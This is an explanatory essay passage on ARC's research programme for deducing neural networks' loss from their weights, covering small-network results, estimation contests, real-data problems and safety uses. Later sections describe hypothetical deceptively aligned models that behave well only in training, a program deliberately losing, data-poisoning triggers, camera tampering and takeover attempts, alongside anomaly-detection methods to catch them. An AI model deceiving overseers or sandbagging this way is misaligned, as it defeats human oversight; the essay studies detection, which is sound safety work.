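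ARC has not reported a counterexample to the conjecture, but it doubts that anyone could prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it expects that nobody can rule out a circuit having the property by pure chance. Evidence for the conjecture would have to come from a specific V that seemed to work. Neyman writes that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

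For a trained network, a counterexample would be a low loss whose best possible explanation had a total surprise far above the bits of optimisation. Researchers could never be sure they had found one, because they might have missed a better explanation. But repeated failure to find good explanations would still count against ARC's view. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and he says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

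## Whether explanations can be found: results on small networks

A developer can use an explanation only if there is a way to find it. ARC's "train and explain" conjecture is that an algorithm E can build an explanation π alongside any training algorithm T, using a comparable amount of compute. This π should let an estimator match sampling.

This is less demanding than it sounds. The accuracy is an average over training runs, so the method may fail on an occasional run. The estimator doesn't have to check that π is true, because the average includes the runs in which E makes a mistake. E only has to explain the structure that T can build in the time T has. The matching sampling principle is the extreme case in which both have unlimited time, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E the most helpful explanation.

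ARC has not yet shown this for any network whose weights were all learned in training. Most results so far come from easier problems. Researchers have analysed tiny trained networks by hand and written algorithms that estimate the average output of networks with random weights.

### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest in *AlgZoo* read a list of random numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, so they use the same weights at every step, and a few units carry information from one step to the next. ARC has analysed three of them, with 10, 32 and 432 parameters.

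The 10-parameter network has two units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its answer depends on the sign of the difference between its two outputs. The plane with axes x₀ and x₁ divides into six wedges, and within each wedge this difference equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive constants a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the network is right.

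The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. In these wedges, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from the correct one. It is wrong only in the thin sliver between the two lines. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC deduced this estimate in a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

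The explanation also does well on surprise accounting. ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them, which takes 14 bits. The comparisons in the first four wedges add 4 bits, and the near-equality of coefficients in each of the other two adds 11. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. ARC also learned from the analysis how to build a perfect version by hand, in which one unit holds x₁ − x₀ when positive and the other holds x₀ − x₁ when positive.

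The 32-parameter network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC again divided the inputs into regions, but used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking each region separately. The resulting estimate is about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network.

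Checking regions one by one stops working as networks get deeper, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-parameter network has 16 units and takes 10 steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns of units switching on and off, although many may never occur. Its weights take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so the optimisation that selected them can't exceed 13,824 bits. If each region added only one bit of surprise, an explanation that checked 14,000 regions would already exceed that limit. It would also take far more computation than sampling.

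### Features without an estimate

For the 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, ARC instead looked for features, which are quantities that the units compute and a person can describe. Two units together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, the first takes the sum of both units' previous values, and the second takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 9, 7, the first unit's values are 0, 3, 9 and the second's are 3, 6, 0, so their sums are 3, 9, 9.

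With three more units, the network can compute what the maximum would be without one of the most recent numbers. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. For example, leaving out each number of 3, 9, 7 in turn gives 9, 7 and 9. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

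However, ARC could not use these discoveries to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC could not decipher. The descriptions of the five units are also only approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complex units.

The features help explain why the network does much better than the 10% it would get by guessing. But its accuracy also depends on how far each unit departs from its simple description, and on what the undeciphered units do. Someone could know everything ARC found and still be unable to tell whether the network's accuracy should be 95% or 85%. An interpretability researcher might reasonably call the five units a success, but by ARC's definition the network remains unexplained.

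When ARC released *AlgZoo*, it said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. In August 2026, Christiano said in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". He presumably meant that ARC couldn't yet succeed with a method that could scale up, since it had already analysed the 10-parameter network by hand.

A commenter replied with what they described as a solution. According to a summary that Anthropic's model Fable wrote for the commenter, a tool called ATLAS calculates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, which exactly matches the measured value. It attributes every mistake to two numbers of neighbouring rank that are too close for the network to separate.

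The exact agreement is a reason for caution. A measurement on a million random lists would typically be off by about 0.0002 by chance, so a figure deduced separately should differ from it slightly. But if someone sorts a sample's mistakes into categories, the categories will always add up to the sample's error rate, whether or not they explain anything. The summary also doesn't include results for noisy copies of this network, which is the test ARC proposed. The commenter kept the code private and offered to show it to ARC, which did not confirm the result in that discussion.

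### Proofs and estimates for the largest number

Proofs are a stricter way to turn knowledge of a network into a number. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project that ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

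A network has only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one can prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the network to find shorter proofs. In one, they consider only simplified lists, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the list 5, 40, 12, 20, these include 5, 40, 5, 20 and 12, 40, 12, 20. They show that if the network is right on all the simplified versions of a list, it must be right on the list itself. For even shorter proofs, they replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst about the resulting errors.

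| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |

All three figures in the last column are true lower bounds, but the last figure is nearly 30 percentage points too low. The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they have to allow for the worst way small errors could combine. A hundred errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

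The experiment supports using a performance figure to test understanding. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description better. But ARC concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to account for every interaction between the network's parts, including those unrelated to why the network succeeds. ARC would rather assume that errors are unrelated unless someone points out a connection.

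Gabriel Wu (2024) took this approach with a similar transformer in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. For each quantity inside the network, the method divides the possible values into ten equally likely groups and keeps the average of each group. It then calculates how these averages change from one operation to the next, treating quantities as independent where their exact relationship would be too hard to work out. The estimate for the trained network was 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990.

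ARC describes such estimates as much closer to the truth than the proofs' lower bounds. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Wu's network took ten different numbers instead of four that could repeat, and its score was the average probability given to the right answer, not the proportion of right answers. The estimator was also less accurate when Wu added random noise to the weights, with estimates about 2.5 percentage points too high on average across 100 noisy copies.

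Sampling would have been at least as good on those copies. With 400 random inputs, the typical error is at most 2.5 points, and running a network this small 400 times should take much less than the three seconds Wu's estimator needed. Wu also strongly suspected that the argument had too much total surprise to count as a full explanation. The work shows that assuming independence can give a good estimate where a proof would give a loose bound, but it doesn't show that a deduced estimate can match sampling on a trained transformer.

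Both projects also relied on people to work out what the network was doing and then write a proof or an estimator to suit it. No algorithm built an explanation during training, so neither project directly tested "train and explain".

### Networks with random weights

ARC has done much better with untrained networks. In 2025 it had a deductive method that was competitive with sampling for estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the positive side of every plane in a large random set. The main result for neural networks came in 2026, when Wu and colleagues published their method for plain layered networks.

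The method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method starts with normally distributed inputs and approximates each layer's cumulants, up to order K, from those of the layer before.

This works in wide random networks because each unit adds up many nearly unrelated contributions. Such sums are close to normal, so the higher-order cumulants are small and the method can leave out most of them. At a fixed depth, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in each layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best version reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor of n, provided the network is wide enough and the target accuracy high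 enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though they expect it to extend to others.

In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the method's squared error was about a thousandth of sampling's for the same computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. It did especially well on rare events. With four hidden layers and computation equal to about 5,700 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, which sampling would almost always miss.

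These methods receive no explanation π, because random weights usually have no structure for one to describe. The results show that deducing an average sometimes takes less computation than measuring it, but they don't show whether an algorithm could find the structure that training creates.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their loss estimate, instead of samples, to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest it may have been less efficient because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the small network's weights became less random as it learned.

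The results also don't carry over to the *AlgZoo* networks that find the second-largest number, even before training. Those networks are recurrent. In 2025 ARC expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, because reusing the same weights makes structure more likely to arise by chance.

### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on these methods. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit in its last layer within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd allows any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. ARC said that estimating the behaviour of trained networks is hard "even for tiny models". It hopes to find good methods for random networks first and then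 adapt them to each step of training.

The first full phase went against that expectation. The networks had 32 layers of 256 units each, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model. In that survey, the best new deductive method had 77% less error than a version of ARC's own algorithm, but still had about eight times as much error as running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. Another entry by the same team combined the two approaches, using a deduced estimate for the ninth layer to correct an average from samples, which reduced the final error by about 18%.

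For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units each, to give ARC's kind of method a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the depth divided by the width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second. Their method had already beaten sampling on networks with a ratio of 1/64, which had four hidden layers of 256 units each.

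The change made the comparison fairer, but it also shows how much of the matching sampling principle remains open. The principle covers every architecture, and nobody yet knows whether a deductive method can match sampling on random networks as they get deeper. A version of the principle for deep trained networks can be true only if a deductive method can do this.

### Training one layer

The closest ARC has come to "train and explain" is its work on a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and gradient descent trains only the weights out of it. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this case but not a full solution.

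Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because training can set the outgoing weights so that the higher-order cumulants, which the method would normally ignore, become the largest. ARC's alternative uses a polynomial in the inputs that closely approximates the network's output before a final activation function. The explanation π consists of the polynomial's coefficients. π has enough room for them if the aim is to match fewer samples than there are hidden units, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them while gradient descent trains the network.

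The estimator then has to calculate the average output from the coefficients, which involves an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not vast, ARC was still looking for a faster way.

This case has all the parts of the conjecture: trained weights, an explanation that the estimator needs, and a proposal for learning it during training. But ARC acknowledges that the setting is narrow. The hidden units compute fixed random features of the input, while in an ordinary network training also changes the features, as it did in the 432-parameter network.

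### The odds, and what failure would mean

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that explanations of neural networks are tractable to find at less than 50-50, though he is more confident that they exist. The history of mathematics gives him some hope, because mathematicians who discovered surprising phenomena by hand could usually explain them by hand too. He hopes that gradient descent could likewise find explanations for the networks it produces.

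Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. These include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, handling real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. ARC would have to achieve them before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano also thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

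The effect of a failure on the choice of target would depend on where it happened. If deductive methods never matched sampling on deep random networks, this would count about equally against all three targets, because each requires averages over a network's outputs.

If researchers succeeded on small networks but failed on large trained ones, that would instead strengthen the case for targeting the probability of a catastrophe, since they would have to leave something out. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 432-parameter network, which does only one task and has no unrelated knowledge to set aside. If researchers can't deduce how often it makes ordinary mistakes, a narrower question would be easier only if the answer depended on a few of its units. Explaining its full input-output function would be harder still, since a complete account of its outputs would also have to give its accuracy.

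Researchers could also conclude that the test is too strict. Understanding the five units that ARC deciphered might already help someone find lists that the network gets wrong, even though it isn't enough to work out the network's accuracy. If such partial knowledge is enough for safety, it matters less that nobody can deduce the loss. ARC keeps the stricter standard because dangerous behaviour could depend on whatever a partial account leaves out. The standard also makes it harder for researchers to mistake a partial account for a complete one. Christiano doubts that any existing approach to interpretability can handle the *AlgZoo* networks, but says that ARC can at least tell that it hasn't finished, because it has a fairly precise idea of what it means by "explain".

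## How real training data complicates the target

The networks in *AlgZoo* take random numbers as input, and ARC chose the formula that generates them. That formula and a network's weights determine the expected loss L, even if nobody can calculate it. A language model learns from internet text, for which nobody has a formula. Its developer has a finite collection of documents and treats it as a sample from a much larger distribution D.

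This matters because L can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to "Obama" after "Barack" and 1% to "Hussein". If the two words follow "Barack" in those proportions in the data, the average loss at that point is 0.08 bits. If each follows half the time, it is 3.3 bits. The weights are the same in both cases, so nobody can deduce the loss from the weights alone.

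In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an early account of its plans, ARC expected an explanation to draw on both the weights and the properties of the input distribution. Those properties follow from the distribution's formula when the inputs are random numbers, but for text someone has to learn them from samples, which seems to break ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones.

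### Facts with no reason inside the network

Matolcsi came to think that ARC's project was most likely to fail at this point. His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". The words go together because Obama won the 2008 election, which had political and economic causes, and so on back to the Big Bang. But none of that history is in the network, so to someone studying the weights, it is a brute fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

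If an explanation may take some facts as given, researchers have to decide which ones. One candidate is "the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to", which fits everything testers have observed. An explanation that assumed it would be worthless for safety, because a deceptively aligned model would also fit it until its release. If the model is deceptive, the explanation has to break the statement down into something like "the model wants power" and "behaving nicely in tests helps it get power".

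Refusing to take anything as given causes the opposite problem. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that knows apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory of gravity. Training never found that theory, so searching for it could take far more computation than training did. Matolcsi adds that ignoring facts about the world and explaining only the model's own thinking would not solve this, because people do many things without knowing why, and he expects the same of AI systems.

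A commenter replied that gradient descent already has to choose which facts to compress and which to memorise. A model doesn't have enough parameters to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and a similar fact for every other object, so it has to compress them into something more general. But it can memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack". The pressure to lower the loss determines which facts the model compresses, so nobody has to specify them. A well-chosen score for explanations might work the same way, so that an explanation would take as given only what the model itself takes as given.

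Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent only has to find a model that performs well, while the search for explanations also has to expose scheming reliably. It has to do this even when the scheming doesn't affect performance and mentioning it doesn't make the explanation any simpler.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network much like the one Matolcsi imagined. They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means an exact match). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that summarised those predictions.

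The researchers got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none of the formulas made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

This test shows how the network extrapolates when it learns a new task, so it is only indirect evidence about how the network predicts orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the activations inside similar networks and found that the number of past positions a network received could change what it learned. When a network received the last 100 positions, they could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse from its activations with an R² of 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it received only the last two, the R² was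 about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the ellipse-fitting networks Keplerian and the force-computing ones Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits better because they were less sensitive to noise.

To explain a Keplerian network's low loss, researchers have to include the fact that orbits are ellipses and describe how the network fits them. They don't have to derive the ellipses from gravity, because that would explain the planets' motion rather than the network.

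### Learning the facts and deducing the rest

Christiano replied to Matolcsi in 2026, after returning to ARC, and said that ARC had changed its view. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, as empirical regularities. Christiano found that frightening, because if the value of a queen can be a brute fact, so can "the model tells the truth".

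ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, where programs generate all the inputs. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, an estimator should be able to deduce that figure. This makes ARC's claims easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on such a system by calling the result an empirical regularity.

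Researchers can now take as given only facts about data from outside the system. ARC plans to learn these facts from samples, then deduce the model's behaviour from the facts and the weights. It prefers the simplest facts that imply the model's performance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, stating how often "Obama" follows "Barack" takes about 31 bits to name the two words, plus a few more to give the frequency.

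"The model M behaves nicely when asked" is a fact about M, so it can only become a fact about the data in a contrived way. In Christiano's example, someone draws texts at random but rejects any on which M would not behave nicely. This is logically possible, but stating it means specifying M, which could take up to 16 trillion bits for a model with a trillion parameters. He argues that no sensible learning method would select such a hypothesis. ARC can therefore rely on a preference for simpler facts instead of drawing a boundary between facts that need explaining and facts that don't.

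That preference doesn't help with pure memorisation. If someone picks a function f at random and trains a network on pairs of x and f(x), no description of the data is shorter than the list of pairs. But Christiano argues that a model needs interesting internal machinery for planning, memory and inference before it can be misaligned, and that researchers can deduce what this machinery does without listing its behaviour as a fact about the data.

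The orbit experiments show a problem with this reply. Newton's law generated the data and is probably the simplest description of it, yet a Keplerian network learned ellipses instead. If researchers strictly preferred simple facts, they would end up looking for gravity again, which was Matolcsi's complaint. Christiano wants to learn roughly the same facts as the model does, using the same kinds of flexible representation as machine learning. That search might well find ellipses about as easily as the network did. But Liu and colleagues changed what a network learned just by changing how many positions it was given, so ARC can't assume that two learners will find the same facts in the same data.

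### Using the loss to choose the facts

Christiano's plan is to learn every fact that helps predict the loss. A model trained by gradient descent learns facts about the world because they help lower the loss, so researchers who follow this plan should have at least every fact that the model could have learned. Learning only the facts that predict the probability of a catastrophe does not offer the same assurance, because the facts that predict it on one set of inputs may be a small part of what the model has learned, and other facts could matter on different inputs.

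ARC's Mike Winer uses an example to show why researchers need to keep up with what a model learns. A model might learn that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. If its overseers don't know this, they can't tell that its refrigerator design is dangerous. ARC wants to add each new fact to the explanation as the model learns it, so that the estimate of catastrophe takes it into account. Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, and he considers that "very loosely correct".

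The argument only works if researchers have to predict the loss very precisely, or predict it separately in many contexts. Suppose knowing how a laboratory monitors its models saves a language model 5 bits on one text in a million. That lowers the average loss by 0.000005 bits, so researchers could ignore this knowledge and still estimate the loss to within a thousandth of a bit. Yet a model that schemes could find it very useful. Christiano also wants to score the learned facts on how well they predict various intermediate quantities, which could identify facts that barely affect the average loss.

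### Sampling the data but not the model

Researchers have to count real requests to find out how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, because they can't work this out from a network's weights. ARC considers this acceptable because, although gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, nothing has optimised the world in that way. Researchers can therefore learn about the world from samples.

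Winer's simplest case has one input, x, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is known but whose mean is not. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, and an analysis of the weights shows that the network makes a mistake exactly when x is above 2. Researchers with T sample inputs could run the network on all of them and count the mistakes, or they could use the inputs only to estimate the mean, then calculate how often a normal variable with that mean exceeds 2.

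If the true mean is 0, the error rate p is 2.28%. For large T, the expected squared errors of the two methods are approximately:

- counting mistakes: p(1 − p)/T = 0.022/T
- estimating the mean first: φ(2)²/T = 0.0029/T

Here φ(2), about 0.054, is the height of the normal curve at 2, which measures how quickly the error rate changes as the mean shifts. Both squared errors shrink in proportion to 1/T, but estimating the mean first makes the squared error 7.6 times smaller. With 1,000 inputs, the typical error falls from 0.47 percentage points to 0.17. Estimating the mean is more accurate because it uses the exact value of each input, whereas counting uses only whether the input was above 2.

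The advantage is much larger for rare mistakes. If the network fails only when x is above 5, the true failure rate is about 1 in 3.5 million. A thousand inputs would almost certainly include no failures, so counting them would give an estimate of zero. Estimating the mean first would typically give an estimate within about 16% of the true rate.

However, this accuracy depends on the distribution being normal. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a faulty sensor that always reports 10. The network's error rate is then about 350 times higher than the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 inputs came from that sensor. By assuming a normal distribution, the researchers would have assumed that the inputs they hadn't seen resembled those they had. ARC forbids that assumption for the model but allows it for the data. Christiano acknowledged in the discussion of *Returning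 to ARC* that hypotheses about the data need to generalise well.

For text, researchers also lack a simple family of distributions to start from. ARC suggests a more realistic starting point might be a generative network that turns random noise into data and has unknown parameters. Estimating those parameters would be far harder than estimating one mean.

### Data with authors

The claim that nothing optimised the data to fool us is more plausible for data about planets than for text. People write to persuade, sell and deceive, and language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. Much of this text is harmless for ARC's purposes. An advertiser who lies is trying to mislead customers, not an estimator, and researchers can learn how often advertisements are false by checking a sample. Similarly, if the training text contains many conversations in which chatbots behave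 well, researchers can take that behaviour as given, but they have to deduce from the new model's weights whether it will behave well too.

ARC makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. Suppose an attacker plants documents in which a strange phrase always comes before malicious code. Researchers could learn this pattern, just as they could learn that "Obama" follows "Barack", and the estimator could use it. But they couldn't learn from the training data how often the phrase will appear after the model's release, because the attacker decides that.

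The model can also shape its own data. In a long conversation, its input includes its earlier replies and people's reactions to them. The transcripts may then show a simple regularity, such as "the conversation stays friendly", that is partly a fact about the model. To apply Christiano's separation, researchers would have to learn only how people respond, and deduce what the model says. If the model chose its words for their effect on people, it could provoke reactions that were rare in the earlier data, and the learned facts would be least reliable for those reactions.

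### Search engines and code interpreters

Many models use tools that are not part of their weights. Matolcsi points out that explaining why a model succeeds with a Python interpreter, a program that runs code, requires explaining why the interpreter works. If the model uses Google, the explanation has to cover what is on the internet. ARC had concluded that an explanation should include as much about the interpreter or the internet as the model has learned. Matolcsi could not see what this would explain, because the model's actual success rate depends on the real internet, while an explanation limited to what the model has learned seems to show only why the model predicts that it will succeed.

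Christiano replied that the target is the real success rate. The explanation would include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator evaluates mathematical expressions accurately. Researchers would learn these facts by observing the tools. If a search engine gives the right answer 90% of the time and the model behaves as if it were always right, the explanation should use 90%.

A code interpreter is itself a program, so researchers could instead include it in the computation and deduce what it does. This would matter most when the model writes the code it runs. The model's own optimisation produced that code, so ARC's reason for trusting data doesn't apply to the results, even if they look like any other outside data to an observer who sees only them.

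### Explanations that appeal to goals

Matolcsi explains why his local shop has food by saying that the staff are fairly competent and that stacking the shelves is their job. He doesn't know where they buy the food or how it gets there. He thinks many events in a world full of people pursuing goals have no other concise explanation.

The same kind of explanation can hide what ARC wants to find. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers check on the diamond through cameras. One could explain that the cameras will show the diamond because the AI wants them to and is competent. That explanation is true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned how much of an explanation ARC would allow to take this form.

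ARC had earlier distinguished two kinds of explanation for why a model predicts well. A "teleological" explanation is that developers trained the model to match reality, while a "mechanistic" one is in terms of weights and inputs. Once researchers have the weights of the model under study, they should be able to explain its behaviour without mentioning the training or its purpose. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that the word "trying" would never appear in the estimator's output. If a model isn't trying to win at chess, the estimator would only give it a lower chance of winning.

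Researchers have no equivalent of weights for a shop's staff, so they would have to learn from observation that the shelves are usually full. This no longer seems acceptable when the AI hires people to guard the diamond or designs another AI to do it, because the diamond's safety then depends on the goals of agents outside the model. Christiano agrees that this leaves real uncertainty about whether the new AI is aligned, and says that the first AI would be uncertain too. ARC hopes to give AI systems that do research the same alignment techniques it gives human researchers, but it doesn't promise that an aligned AI will build aligned successors.

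### Work that ARC has postponed

Winer writes that ARC has spent "very little time" on real data, although he thinks the problem has recently become a series of bounded technical questions. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts observable phenomena in "phase 2" of the project.

Christiano defends this order because he expects that ARC could test the separation fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and that if the project fails, it will probably fail there too. Hilton also expects the problem to become more concrete once researchers have a working notion of explanation, though he wants some work on both in parallel. Matolcsi worries that tasks like finding the second-largest number avoid the questions that concern him most. He suspects that even a method for explaining a wide range of algorithmic networks would need something like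 a solution to the problem of empirical regularities.

Christiano denies that ARC is playing a "shell game" by moving the hard part of the problem out of sight. ARC discussed the same suspicion in 2022, when the worry was that all the difficulty lay in finding explanations. It answered that formally defining an explanation would at least make the search a well-posed problem. The matching sampling principle now gives a precise goal for inputs from a known distribution. For real data, ARC has described simple cases such as the unknown mean, but these are far from a precise goal for a language model trained on the internet.

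## Whether explaining the loss would reveal dangerous behaviour

Even if ARC could deduce from a language model's weights why its loss on real text is low, this alone would not make the model safe, because the loss mostly measures ordinary mistakes. ARC has two ideas for using the explanation to make models safer. One is to predict how well the model will do on different inputs. The other is mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether the model's success on a new input has the same cause as its success in training.

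### Predicting the loss on new inputs

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He thinks that someone who understood why this model's answers were good could predict when they would get worse. Suppose the model gets 2% of questions wrong when it believes it is in training and 90% wrong when it doesn't. The plan would then go roughly like this:

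1. Researchers build an explanation, π, of the 2% error rate on the training distribution, where every input contains signs of training. π includes the fact that the model looks for those signs.
2. They describe a new distribution in which half of the inputs lack the signs.
3. The estimator uses the weights and π to deduce the error rate on the new distribution, which is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 90% = 46%.
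4. The developers include this figure in the loss and train the model to lower it.

Developers already try to influence how models generalise, for example by changing the architecture or the order of the training data, but the loss measures performance only on the training distribution. Christiano wants a loss that also covers situations nobody can create in a laboratory.

As in Christiano's chess case, the estimator would give only a chance of success, not the model's motives. Suppose a chess program normally wins 90% of its games but deliberately loses to one opponent, whom it meets once in a thousand games. Its predicted win rate over all games would fall only to 89.91%, but its predicted chance against that opponent would be almost zero. A low chance could also mean that the opponent is very strong, so researchers would have to ask more questions to find out that the program wasn't trying.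 If changing only the opponent's name raised the predicted chance to 90%, they could rule out the opponent's strength as the explanation.

Christiano would look for takeover attempts in the same way. Researchers could ask the estimator how likely it is that "something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident", and he expects the answer to jump when a model starts trying to take over. This fails if the model can take over without leaving anything for an investigator to notice. Researchers could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but calls the result "far from bulletproof". To fix the remaining weaknesses, researchers would have to ask about the causes of what they observe, not just the observations.

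### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to deal with those causes. In ARC's main example, an AI predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and its developers use the predictions to choose plans for protecting a diamond. They want to reject plans in which a thief takes the diamond and fools the cameras. The method has four steps:

1. The developers collect situations in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is in the vault.
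2. They find an explanation, π, of why the AI predicts a diamond on camera in these situations. It might be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so it reflects light in the same way from one moment to the next.
3. For a new plan, the AI again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. The developers check whether π accounts for this prediction.
4. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspect.

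Suppose under the new plan, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation relied on the atoms staying where they were, so it no longer applies.

In practice, π would include many mechanisms, and even careful developers might let a few cases of tampering into the training data. ARC therefore suggests a rule with a small allowance, ε, set higher than the share of cases with a bad cause. Suppose there are three reasons for the diamond to appear on camera in training: nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), a guard stopped the thief (9.9999%), or someone tampered with the cameras (0.0001%). With ε at 0.001%, any set of reasons that covers at least 99.999% of cases counts as "plausibly good". The developers flag a new case if some plausibly good set does not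 account for it.

If the developers leave out tampering, the other two reasons still cover 99.9999% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set. That set can't explain a new case of tampering, so the developers flag it. If they leave out the guard, the remaining reasons cover only about 90% of cases, so every plausibly good set includes the guard, and the developers don't flag a new case in which a guard stops a thief. The developers don't have to identify the bad reasons, as long as they know that bad reasons are rare.

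ARC hopes that the same method would catch deceptive alignment. Its example is a model that predicts videos but wants to produce as many paperclips as possible. In training, the model predicts accurately to survive, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the world. After release, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its answers now vary with its strategy. If the detector flags a case where this happens, the developers can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or nobody may be able to judge the flagged case well enough for retraining.

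### How little a rare disaster adds

The main objection to both ideas is that an explanation of the loss may leave out the dangerous behaviour. If a behaviour occurs with probability p and raises the loss by at most B when it occurs, it adds at most p × B to the expected loss. With p = 10⁻⁹ and B = 10 bits, that is at most 10⁻⁸ bits. An estimate can omit the behaviour and still be accurate to 10⁻⁴ bits, because the allowed error is 10,000 times larger than the behaviour's contribution.

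A more accurate estimate would take a lot of computation. If the variance of the loss is about 1, it takes around 10¹⁶ samples to measure the loss to within 10⁻⁸, and an estimator that did no better than sampling could need just as much computation. Even a perfectly accurate estimate wouldn't help if the behaviour never occurred on the training distribution, because the loss would be the same whether or not the model would behave dangerously elsewhere.

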